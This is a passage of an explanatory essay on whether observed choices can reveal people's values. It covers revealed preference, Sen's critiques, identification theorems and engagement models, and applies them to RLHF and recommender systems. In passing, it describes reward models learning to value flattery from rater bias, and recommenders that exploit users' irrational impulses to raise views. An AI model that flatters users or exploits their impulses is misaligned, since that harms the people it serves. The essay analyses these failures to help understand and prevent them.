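# Whether observed preferences can separate genuine values from social pressure, addiction and passing fads

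## Revealed preference and the argument that it mixes values with other motives

Revealed preference is a method, first developed in economics, for working out what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper buys coffee when they could have bought tea, an economist infers that the shopper prefers coffee. Economists use such inferences to judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and engineers use similar inferences from clicks and ratings to build recommendation systems and chatbots.

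People sometimes act on a value, which is a standard for choosing that they think matters in itself, not only as a means. They also act on impulse, under pressure from others, out of addiction, or because something is in fashion. The bundling problem is the objection that revealed preferences mix values with these other influences and don't show which is which. If the objection holds, no amount of watching what people do can by itself show what they value.

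### How choices reveal an ordering

A preference ordering ranks options by which ones a person prefers, without giving the reasons. For example, Ana's office canteen serves two lunches each day. On Monday she chooses salad over soup, on Tuesday a burger over salad, and on Wednesday a burger over soup. The only ranking that fits all three choices is burger, then salad, then soup. An economist can assign these lunches numbers called utilities, such as 3, 2 and 1, and describe Ana as choosing the available lunch with the highest number. The numbers 100, 7 and 2 would work just as well, because only their order matters.

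Part of the method's appeal is that it can fail. When a person chooses once between each pair of three options, the choices can come out in eight ways, and only six fit a ranking. If Ana had taken the soup on Wednesday, she would have chosen burger over salad, salad over soup and soup over burger, which fits no ranking. Economists also use a simpler test, the weak axiom of revealed preference, which says that a person who picks one option when a second is available should not pick the second on another day when the first is available.

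A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Ana might well say in a survey that she prefers salad. Surveys can cover options that no canteen serves yet, but respondents give up nothing by answering, so many economists trust choices more.

*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) aims to replace revealed preference but gives a generous account of why it has lasted. Choices carry detailed information about how each person wants to live in their own circumstances, and they reflect priorities that people have kept when facing real trade-offs. People who are neither introspective nor eloquent can still choose, and others can verify their choices through purchase histories, voting records and similar evidence. Setting those choices aside also raises a worry about paternalism, because if people know best how to run their own lives, an official or engineer who does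 so seems to be claiming to know better. Edelman answers that people may indeed know best and have wise values, but that their choices do not settle what those values are.

A lecture from the IFS, a London economic research institute, defends revealed preference against the complaint that it predicts too little when people pass its tests and explains too little when they fail. According to the lecture, newer methods give a powerful test of rationality, describe how tastes change when choices do not fit a single ranking, and put tight bounds on the welfare costs of price and tax changes. Estimating those welfare costs moves the method from predicting what people will buy to measuring how well off they are.

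### Samuelson's warning and Sen's objections

The American economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938 to study demand, meaning what consumers buy as prices and incomes change. In a passage that Edelman quotes, Samuelson gave his personal opinion that nothing in his paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", the study of which arrangements leave people better off, except by exposing how traditional theory had confused the two subjects. Studying demand often doesn't require knowing people's motives. A grocer deciding how much coffee to stock does not need to know whether customers love it or depend on it.

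The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the warning into a sustained critique. His *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither confesses than if both do. Suppose both stay silent because they follow a rule of loyalty. An observer who infers preferences from behaviour will conclude that each prefers silence, as if each cared about the other's sentence. But each would still gain, by his own reckoning, from confessing. The observer has mistaken the rule the suspects follow for what they want for themselves.

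Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977) criticized how revealed preference theory defines its terms. If a theorist treats any choice of one thing over another as revealing a preference, and defines utility as a number attached to that preference, a consistent person cannot help maximizing utility, whether they are "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist or a class conscious militant". Looking back at his 1973 paper, Sen wrote that the approach presumes too little, because there are sources of information about preference and welfare other than choice, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which the chooser's welfare is only one. He credited the philosopher Derek Parfit with the further point that the future interests people take into account today may not match those interests as they will see them when the time comes. This can happen with an everyday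 impulse purchase.

Sen granted that observations could refute the theory, since people can choose inconsistently, but he thought the tests were hard to run in daily life. People like variety, so a single choice is a poor unit of study, and over a longer period a change of taste looks much like an inconsistency. The methods that the IFS lecture describes answer part of this complaint, but they do not reveal motives, because an altruist and an egoist can both make perfectly consistent choices.

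In the same essay, Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes a person feel sick, and the person acts to stop it, Sen calls that sympathy, because the suffering of others has lowered the person's own welfare. If the person doesn't feel worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to act against it, he calls that commitment. Both people might give the same sum to the same campaign, which would bring the sympathetic donor some relief. But the committed donor may choose an option they expect to leave them worse off than another available one, and then anyone who infers the donor's welfare from the donation will get it wrong.

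Sen is questioning here whether we can infer people's welfare from their choices, while the bundling problem concerns whether we can infer their values. A donation made out of commitment is a bad guide to how well off the donor is but a rather good guide to what the donor values. Sen's more basic point, that the donation looks the same whether or not commitment motivates it, still applies to the bundling problem.

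### The bundling argument

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, bring this line of criticism to AI. The paper, by some thirty researchers, calls for AI systems and institutions to work from richer descriptions of what people care about, which the authors name thick models of value. Part of their case is that preference orderings cannot do the job. They make the point in a few dense paragraphs, which come apart into these steps:

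1. A preference ordering ranks options and leaves out the reasons for the ranking.
2. An ordering can therefore carry the effects of anything that influences choice, including values, impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and momentary fads.
3. When someone builds the ordering from observed behaviour, every influence that reached the behaviour enters the ordering.
4. Different influences can produce the same behaviour, and when they do, the orderings are identical.
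5. To separate the influences, an analyst has to decide which conditions spoil a choice, or what would count as choosing with full information, and the ordering does not supply that decision.
6. Revealed preferences on their own therefore cannot show which choices express a person's values, and they are a limited measure of what benefits people.

Step 4 rests on a single example. Edelman and colleagues write that when someone puts career before relationships, the choice looks identical whether it comes from internal ambition or external social pressure. Two lawyers might each accept a promotion in a distant city and cancel a third holiday with friends, one because she has wanted to argue cases before a high court since she was a student, and the other because she dreads what her family would say if she turned the job down. Any preference ordering inferred from these choices puts career first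 for both. Yet a good friend would treat them differently, perhaps helping the first clear her evenings for work and asking the second whether she wanted the job at all.

Edelman gives an earlier example of pressure from circumstances rather than from other people's opinions. Janet takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way she can feed her children. If anything, he writes, she prefers a better situation in which she could choose by her values. But her employment record is also compatible with another possibility he leaves open, that she was looking for a way to take responsibility for her family and the job expresses that value.

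Economists and philosophers have long known about such cases and have proposed repairs, such as rules for excluding choices that people make under conditions like addiction. Step 5 is the claim by Edelman and colleagues that each repair relies on a judgement about human flourishing or authenticity from outside the preference framework. They add that researchers need such judgements even before they analyse the data. There are infinitely many possible comparisons between options, so a researcher studying a person's values has to choose a few to ask about. To find out whether someone values integrity, for example, a researcher would ask about trade-offs between telling the truth and being kind, or between keeping a promise and giving in to pressure. A researcher who did not already understand integrity would have no reason to choose those questions.

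### Three claims that need separate support

The argument contains claims of very different strength, and readers can easily accept the strongest on the evidence for the weakest.

One claim in the argument is that a preference ordering *can* encode any motive. This is true almost by definition, but it is a weak objection on its own, because a ranking written after a month of careful reflection on what matters most would also be a preference ordering. Edelman and colleagues list school choice mechanisms, in which parents submit a ranked list of schools, alongside recommender systems that maximize engagement. Both use orderings, but the parents had a chance to think. Step 3 of the argument concerns orderings built from observed behaviour, so it does not apply to the parents' lists in the same way.

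Another claim is that orderings built from behaviour *do* mix motives. That is an empirical matter, and the answer surely varies between choices. Mixing may hardly matter when someone chooses between two brands of rice, but it may matter a great deal for cigarettes or a social media feed. The career example makes mixing plausible, but it cannot show how common or how large it is.

The claim that *no further choice data could separate the motives* is much stronger, and Edelman and colleagues come close to it when they write that revealed preferences bundle everything together "without any way to differentiate". The example of the two lawyers doesn't establish this, because it shows only that one kind of choice, in one setting, fails to separate ambition from pressure. Suppose both lawyers later move abroad, where nobody from home can see what they do, and one of them cuts her hours while the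 other carries on as before. Those later choices would seem to help tell their motives apart.

How much the choice reveals depends on what the observer assumes. The lawyer who cut her hours may have escaped the pressure, or she may have grown tired of the law, which is again Sen's problem of changing tastes. The lawyer who carried on may be ambitious, or she may have absorbed her family's expectations so thoroughly that she follows them even when nobody is watching. Treating the private choice as more authentic already assumes a view about which circumstances bring out a person's values, and the choices themselves do not establish that view.

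Sen later reached a similar conclusion about the consistency test itself. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argued that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something external to choice, such as objectives, values or norms. In a familiar example, a guest takes nothing when one apple is left in a bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. These choices violate the weak axiom, since the guest picked nothing over an apple and then an apple over nothing. Anyone who knows that polite people do not take the last piece of fruit can see that the choices are consistent.

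The apple example shows that richer choice data can help. By changing what is in the bowl, an observer can reveal a social norm that a single choice could not. But a guest who suspected that a lone leftover apple must be bad would make the same choices, so the data rule out some explanations and still leave more than one. Whether that is always so, for any amount of choice data, is a mathematical question that examples cannot settle. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 impossibility theorem that bears on it.

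### Choices and ratings as training data

For most of its history, the bundling problem concerned how economists measure welfare. It has become more pressing because engineers now build systems that learn from people's choices and then act on what they learn, often when interacting with those same people.

Recommender systems are the clearest example. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, many papers in the field treat recommendation as the problem of showing users the items they are most likely to engage with, and assume that users find those items most rewarding. Measures of engagement include clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for the recommender, then a count of daily active users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. If the engagement metric includes compulsive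 scrolling, nobody can remove it from the later figures.

Chatbots learn from a different kind of choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. (A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model from the comparisons directly.) To get from comparisons to scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one, which researchers call Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two answers A and B with utilities U(A) and U(B), this gives

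P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better answer. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the answer with the higher utility. With β = 1 and a utility gap of 1, the rater picks the better answer about 73% of the time.

The formula allows only for random error, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people depart from their best choices in systematic ways. If raters as a group lean towards answers that flatter them, random error can't explain the pattern, so a model that fits the data well will give flattery a higher utility. The formula treats anything that consistently pushes choices in one direction as something people want. Strictly speaking, a rater who compares two answers on request is giving a stated preference, but the rating, like a purchase, still doesn't show the reason for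 the choice.

Researchers working on aligning AI with human values rarely ask whether preferences are the right thing to collect. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on the subject and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. They also describe a shift from human annotators towards synthetic data and language models as judges, which they think risks closing off other ways for people to contest what the models treat as valuable.

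### Preference as an all-things-considered judgement

Defenders of preferences can reply that the bundling argument uses the wrong sense of "preference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in ordinary speech the word can mean a comparative evaluation, a favouring of one thing or a ranking by choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total subjective comparative evaluations, meaning a person's own judgements that one thing is better than another, taking into account everything the person thinks relevant.

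On Hausman's definition, a choice is evidence of a preference, but the evidence can mislead. Whether Janet accepts the job depends on which jobs are open to her and what she believes about them, as well as on how she evaluates the work. An observer who knew she had no other offer would not conclude that she liked the job.

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner rejects both Hausman's account of what economists mean by "preference" and his view that they are right to mean it. Angner argues that preferences in economics do not need an explicit definition like Hausman's, though he allows that Hausman has given a useful model of the theory. If Angner is right, nobody can settle what a set of choice data measures by appealing to what economists mean by "preference".

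Even if Hausman is right, his reply makes revealed preference more complicated and harder to check, which removes much of its appeal. A purchase history does not show what the buyer believed or which options were out of reach, so an observer has to ask or make assumptions.

The reply also fails to distinguish the two lawyers. The lawyer who dreads her family's reaction may weigh it along with everything else and sincerely conclude that taking the promotion is better overall. Her ambitious colleague reaches the same conclusion, so both have the same preference in Hausman's sense as well as the same record of choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that an all-things-considered judgement carries as little information as a disposition to choose, because it too registers only that one option is better than another. Hausman could accept this, since he set out to define preference,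 not value. But an AI system that had learned both lawyers' total evaluations perfectly would still have no basis for treating them differently.

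## Formal results on what choices alone can show

Suppose that Tom has ten free evenings. On seven he scrolls through a social media feed, and on the other three he phones a friend. Under the Boltzmann rule, with the rationality parameter β set to 1, the utility gap between the two activities is the logarithm of the odds:

U(scroll) − U(phone) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Different combinations of lasting value and momentary pull can produce the same total of 0.85, so a developer can't conclude from it that Tom likes scrolling better. Suppose his lasting values put scrolling 0.50 below phoning, and a momentary pull towards the feed adds 1.35 whenever the phone is in his hand. The rule would still predict that he scrolls seven evenings in ten. A lasting value of −2 with a pull of 2.85 would give the same prediction. Watching Tom for a thousand evenings would give a more exact estimate of the total,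 but wouldn't show how much of it comes from value and how much from pull.

Economists and statisticians call this a problem of identification. Data identify a quantity if enough data of the same kind would leave only one possible value for it. Once someone has fixed β, data on Tom's evenings identify the total but not his lasting value.

The rival explanations predict different choices on evenings that nobody has observed yet. If Tom had to settle his plans a day ahead, he would choose scrolling about 38% of the time if its pull works only in the moment, but still 70% of the time if he simply likes scrolling better.

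Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey two fields that have worked on identification separately. Economists estimate preferences from sequences of choices, and computer scientists use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function, meaning a score for each action in each situation, from behaviour. The two fields arrived at essentially the same formula, and in both, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Both also assume that people maximize expected reward, which can work well. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved route quality by 16 to 24%. But people rarely choose a route out of craving or to please their families, so this success is little evidence that the assumption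 works for choices made for those reasons.

### A person as a planner and a reward function

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved the impossibility theorem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. They examined what an observer could infer from people's choices without assuming that people choose well.

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so further observation could add nothing. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if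 the planner, applied to that reward function, produces π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into π. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π, which proves the theorem. Even complete knowledge of what a person does therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple. If Tom scrolls when he is tired and phones when he is rested, they describe him like this:

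- Tom is indifferent to everything (his reward is zero everywhere), and his planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- Tom gets a reward of 1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Tom gets a reward of −1 for whatever he in fact does and 0 for anything else, and he always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

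Even ordinary explanations of the same choice can conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence, and she stays in. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him with a big win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both planners are ordinary.

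Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no choice and does no harm. Others disappear once an observer has watched a rational person in enough different environments. But the ambiguity about planners can remain however many environments the observer sees, because a new planner can account for whatever the person does in each.

The practical harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one a policy achieves. They borrow a bound from work on corrupted reward signals. For every policy an AI system might follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have. Suppose an assistant must either open Tom's feed or dial his friend, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to him. If it always picks the same one, its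 regret could be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less. Watching Tom for years does not improve that guarantee unless the assistant also assumes something about how he plans.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the theory.

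Applying the planner to the reward function in any compatible pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each of the three odd accounts of Tom consists of the policy plus a few lines of code, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. Every sensible account of Tom also has a counterpart of nearly the same length in which he hates everything he loves in the original, because reversing the sign of the rewards and having the planner reverse it back takes only a few more characters.

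Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the odd ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would also need a judgement about what counts as a bias, and such judgements vary between cultures and even within one person. This argument about length is a conjecture, which they support with qualitative reasons. The argument about the twin is firmer, though it requires a programming language in which flipping a sign is easy.

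Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the odd accounts among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each odd account has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three odd accounts, but an observer could then treat Tom as indifferent in some situations and as wanting whatever he does in the others.

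The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but not inference with modest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions plus enough data will be sufficient. They point out that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare them to the labelled examples that engineers use in training. One assumption they describe is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a positive thing.

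This theorem concerns separating what people aim at from how well they pursue it, which is a different problem from bundling. The lawyer who dreads her family's reaction may be planning perfectly, so even her correct reward function would include the social pressure.

### Adding assumptions about how people go wrong

According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the theorem means researchers must either assume a model of how people behave or learn one from data. Learning one by supervised methods requires examples labeled with the correct rewards, which someone has to supply.

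*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that jointly infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and susceptibility to temptation. The program uses the Boltzmann rule but divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

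Their example is a small town with a vegetarian café and two donut stores. A person who doesn't foresee temptation sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. A person who does foresee it takes a longer route that avoids the store. The detour is informative, because someone who simply preferred donuts would have no reason to make it. The program calculates how probable each of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error is, given the route.

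In one test, the person ate donuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts, while the program, which allowed for temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% said the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. That result is hard to distinguish from an even split, though they present it as a match with the program. When participants didn't know whether the person was familiar with the town, false beliefs, such as not knowing that the closer donut store was open, scored higher than temptation as explanations. The same was true for the program.

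The program can separate temptation from preference because Evans and colleagues assumed that the value of a meal before discounting is the preference and that discounting is a departure from it. Most people would accept this for donuts, but it is a normative assumption, and it would be harder to defend against someone who thinks present pleasures really do matter more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that any list of known biases will be incomplete. They suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, an idea called resource rationality. On this view, a habit can save the effort of planning. Tom might scroll when he is tired because it saves him from deciding whom to call. They write that this assumption "may avoid" the identification problem.

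The caution is appropriate because resource rationality rules out the Tom who always picks what he likes least, since he is not making good use of anything, but does not by itself rule out the Tom who wants to do exactly what he does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize that excluding him also requires a limit on reward functions. Without one, an observer who sees someone buy ten apples and then two oranges can always fit a utility function that gives a score of 1 to exactly that sequence. They propose treating utility functions that are too hard to compute or maximize as less plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered similar ideas and thought they would be extremely difficult to put into practice. Limited attention may also explain a good deal of scrolling, but it is less clear how it would explain craving or fear of disapproval.

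Most methods assume that a person's way of choosing is fixed, even though people learn what they like as they go. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from someone who is still learning, without assuming that the person is close to optimal or always takes the option that currently looks best.

### Choosing between menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) showed in *Temptation and Self-Control* how choices between menus can reveal temptation. For example, a woman decides in the morning, before she is hungry, where to have lunch. One restaurant serves only a vegetarian dish, another serves only a hamburger, and a third serves both. If she prefers the vegetarian restaurant to the one that serves both, adding the hamburger has made the menu worse for her. Someone who judged each restaurant by its best dish would never mind an extra option.

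Their central axiom is Set Betweenness: if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a person who satisfies this and three more standard axioms behaves as if each option had two scores. One score, u, ranks the options when the person can commit to one in advance, and the other, v, measures how tempting each option is. The value of a menu is

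U(menu) = highest (u + v) on the menu − highest v on the menu

Suppose the vegetarian dish has u = 4 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 1 and v = 2. The vegetarian-only menu is worth 4 and the hamburger-only menu is worth 1. With both dishes available, she compares 4 with 3 and picks the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger takes 2 off the menu's value, leaving 2. Her lunch record looks like that of someone who likes vegetarian food and isn't tempted by hamburgers. If the hamburger's temptation score were 4, she would compare 4 with 5 and give in, and the menu with both dishes would be worth 1, the same as the hamburger-only menu. Her lunch record would then look like that of someone who loves hamburgers. In both cases, her choice of restaurant in the morning would reveal the temptation.

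This pattern is an exception to the claim by Edelman and colleagues that revealed preferences cannot distinguish between motives. Tom might show the same pattern by paying for an app that blocks the feed in the evening. Such an app is a commitment device, and later experiments have tested how often people want restrictions of this kind.

The method reveals temptation only if the person foresees it, because someone who expects to resist easily has no reason to avoid the restaurant with both dishes. It also relies on Set Betweenness, which can fail. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate, so that a person could cope with crisps or with chocolate but find a table with both worse than either. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the axiom excludes plausible forms of temptation and proposes alternatives.

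A preference for a shorter menu also does not show what kind of influence the person wants to escape. The lawyer who dreads her family's reaction may prefer not to be offered the promotion, just as the diner prefers a menu without the hamburger, and the formula would count her family's pressure as temptation. A choice made in advance may not express a value either. A person who diets harshly out of shame may also choose the vegetarian restaurant, and her morning ranking then reflects the shame. Gul and Pesendorfer say that people are unambiguously better off without temptations they would have ranked lower in advance, but this depends on judging welfare by the earlier ranking.

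Combining different kinds of choice can help further. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) studies a model in which people's choices between menus depend on both their private information and how intensely they scrutinize the options. Different mixtures of the two can produce the same ranking of menus. But people's later choices from the menus identify their information, and the ranking then identifies how intensely they scrutinize the options.

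*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes a related test for separating temptation from uncertainty about the future. An experimenter offers a choice between a reward now and another later, then delays both. Neither reward is then immediate, so anyone who was giving in to temptation should become more patient. This test would separate the two versions of Tom, for whom a day's notice made the difference between 38% and 70%.

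### How little the timing of a choice reveals

Economists have often looked for evidence of temptation in records of when people complete tasks. A person who puts off an unpleasant task until the deadline seems to have present bias, meaning they give too much weight to the present. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, showed that these records identify much less than researchers had hoped.

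Delay is hard to interpret because it can be sensible. The inconvenience of paying a parking fine varies from day to day, so a patient person may wait for a convenient day. Heidhues and Strack compared two imaginary people with thirty days to pay, one who is consistent over time and one who multiplies the importance of everything after today by 0.8. The researchers made the two behave almost identically by giving them slightly different patterns of daily inconvenience. On every day, their chances of paying if they have not already done so differ by less than half a percentage point, and both chances are just over 73% on the last day.

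They then proved a general result for people who either fully understand their own present bias or are completely unaware of it. For any degree of present bias, including none, and any record in which the chance of finishing never falls as the deadline approaches, some fixed pattern of costs and benefits would produce that record. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the data whether someone is present-biased without further information about those costs and benefits.

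Assumptions that researchers make for convenience can determine the result. In another example, the imaginary person has a present-bias parameter of 1, meaning no present bias. The analyst knows the exact chance of finishing in each of five periods and the mean and spread of the payoffs, and guesses only the shape of the payoff distribution. The correct shape gives an estimate of 1. A normal distribution gives about 0.82, and an extreme value distribution, which economists often choose to simplify the mathematics, gives about 0.57. Some of the wrong guesses fit so closely that an analyst with ordinary, noisy data would struggle to notice the mistake.

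An analyst can learn more by also observing how much the person would pay in each period to keep the option of waiting. In one example, five periods of such data still reveal almost nothing about present bias, but twenty identify it closely, provided the analyst already knows how the person discounts the long-run future.

Heidhues and Strack's result is consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's because the two concern different kinds of choice. Heidhues and Strack study when people act, given a fixed set of options, as when someone pays a fine on the last day. In Gul and Pesendorfer, people choose which options they will have, as they do when they pick a restaurant. A few choices of this kind may reveal more about temptation than a large record of when people act.

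### Two systems and one session length

Recommender systems mostly record what people do once they are using a service. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a model of what can go wrong even if a platform sincerely wants to make its users happy. The model divides a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2".

1. The user sees items one after another. While system 2 still wants more, each item is worth v to it on average. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead.
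2. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, though they still cost W.
3. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". System 2 can end the session only after an item that does not appeal to system 1.
4. System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, and does so only if it expects to gain overall.

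A session therefore has a wanted part, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts p/(1 − p). The expected length of the session T and the user's expected net benefit S are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Take v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and let the platform gradually make its content more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Average items viewed (T) | Net benefit to the user (S) |
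|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes only engagement, shown in the middle column, which triples as the user's benefit falls to nothing. The user then abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks where the user gains nothing.

A platform could not solve the problem by looking at the full distribution of session lengths, however many sessions it recorded, because the distribution and the formula for T both stay the same if p and q trade places. A user with q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 and a user with q = 0.5 and p = 0.75 would have the same distribution, with an average session of 5 items, but the first would gain 7 and the second 1.

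Users may gain from some moreishness if each item's value rises with it. With the same numbers but v = 3 + 2p, the user's benefit rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, then falls. Engagement is a good guide to welfare when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all the content has roughly equal value, but a platform cannot confirm from session lengths that it meets those conditions.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users. If reported satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably moreish. A platform could also compare how long people wanted to stay with how long they did. In the third row of the table, the user wanted two items and viewed five. Decisions to open the app are also informative, since in this model system 2 makes them, much as the diner chooses a restaurant before she is hungry. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*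 (2025) uses a similar division, in which system 2 decides whether to engage and system 1 decides for how long. It asks how much foresight users need to steer an algorithm towards their own interests.

Gorman and Armstrong's simulation shows what a recommender might do with more information about its users. Each day, it picks one of 1,000 videos. Each video has five features that relate to a user's preferences and five, such as cliffhangers, that exploit irrationality. The chance that the user watches to the end depends on how closely the video matches the user on both sets. When the system had full information about its users and picked videos to get completed views, users finished about 77% of them but were worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of about −2.4. When the system picked the videos users would most prefer, they finished only 46%, but their average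 reward was about +3.

The formula for completing a video treats the two sets of features identically, so swapping the labels "preference" and "irrationality" would not change any prediction about viewing. Gorman and Armstrong know which features matter to the user because they specified this when they built the simulation. They conclude that it would be better for AI systems to learn values directly than to learn biases and work backwards from behaviour.

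### Options that people never noticed or never saw

People also fail to choose things because they never considered them. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of models, demand data cannot distinguish options that people overlook from options they dislike. Any pattern of choices by people who consider only some products could also come from people who consider every product but have different tastes.

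The same paper shows that this ambiguity is sometimes harmless. As long as the set of products that people consider stays the same, the usual calculation of how much money would compensate them for a price change is correct either way. An economist studying a tax may therefore not need to know why nobody buys a certain brand. But the reason does matter for whether a recommender should show someone a hobby they have not tried, because they may have rejected it or never heard of it.

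*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) reports that if people's mistakes come from the way prices affect their attention, observing how their choices change with prices is enough to identify welfare, even though the choices themselves are unreliable. The analyst must already know that people make this kind of mistake. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that several other established models of imperfect choice remain unidentified even when an analyst sees what people choose from every possible menu.

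Choices on a platform are harder to interpret because someone else selects the menu. If a feed mostly shows football to people who already like football, their clicks partly reflect that selection. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) shows that analysts can correct for this by taking into account how often each menu appears. Many datasets contain this information, but analysts usually discard it. These frequencies limit what people's preferences could be, and comparing enough suitably different markets can identify the preferences exactly. The result is still only a ranking, however, and it would reflect any compulsive clicking.

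An observer who could see the reasoning behind a person's behaviour would have more evidence of what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, for example, either calculates odds or reads Bob's manner, and anyone who could see which would have good evidence of what she wants. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) considers how far brain measurements can provide such evidence. They can separate two models that fit the same choices if the models predict different brain signals, and they can detect a craving that a person would describe poorly an hour later. But the paper states that "no measurement of any kind selects the welfare criterion itself". A scan might show that Tom feels a strong pull whenever he reaches for his phone, but someone would still have to decide whether a want that comes with such a pull counts as his own.

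## Philosophical accounts of which wants are a person's own

Philosophers have mostly asked which wants are a person's own while arguing about free will. A kleptomaniac who steals a scarf does what he wants in one sense, but many people hesitate to say he acts freely. To explain this hesitation, philosophers have to say how his want to steal differs from an ordinary want, and their answers also bear on the bundling problem.

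In a hypothetical example, Paul buys heroin every day and wishes he could stop. Ruth practises law because her parents wanted her to, but she would much rather paint. Colin has spent £600 on collectible dolls since the spring, when everyone in his office began buying them. Ruth's story follows one in *Recommended Selves*, Étienne Brown's (2026) paper on authenticity and recommendation algorithms. An observer with only their records would conclude that Paul prefers heroin, Ruth prefers law and Colin prefers dolls.

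### Wanting to want something

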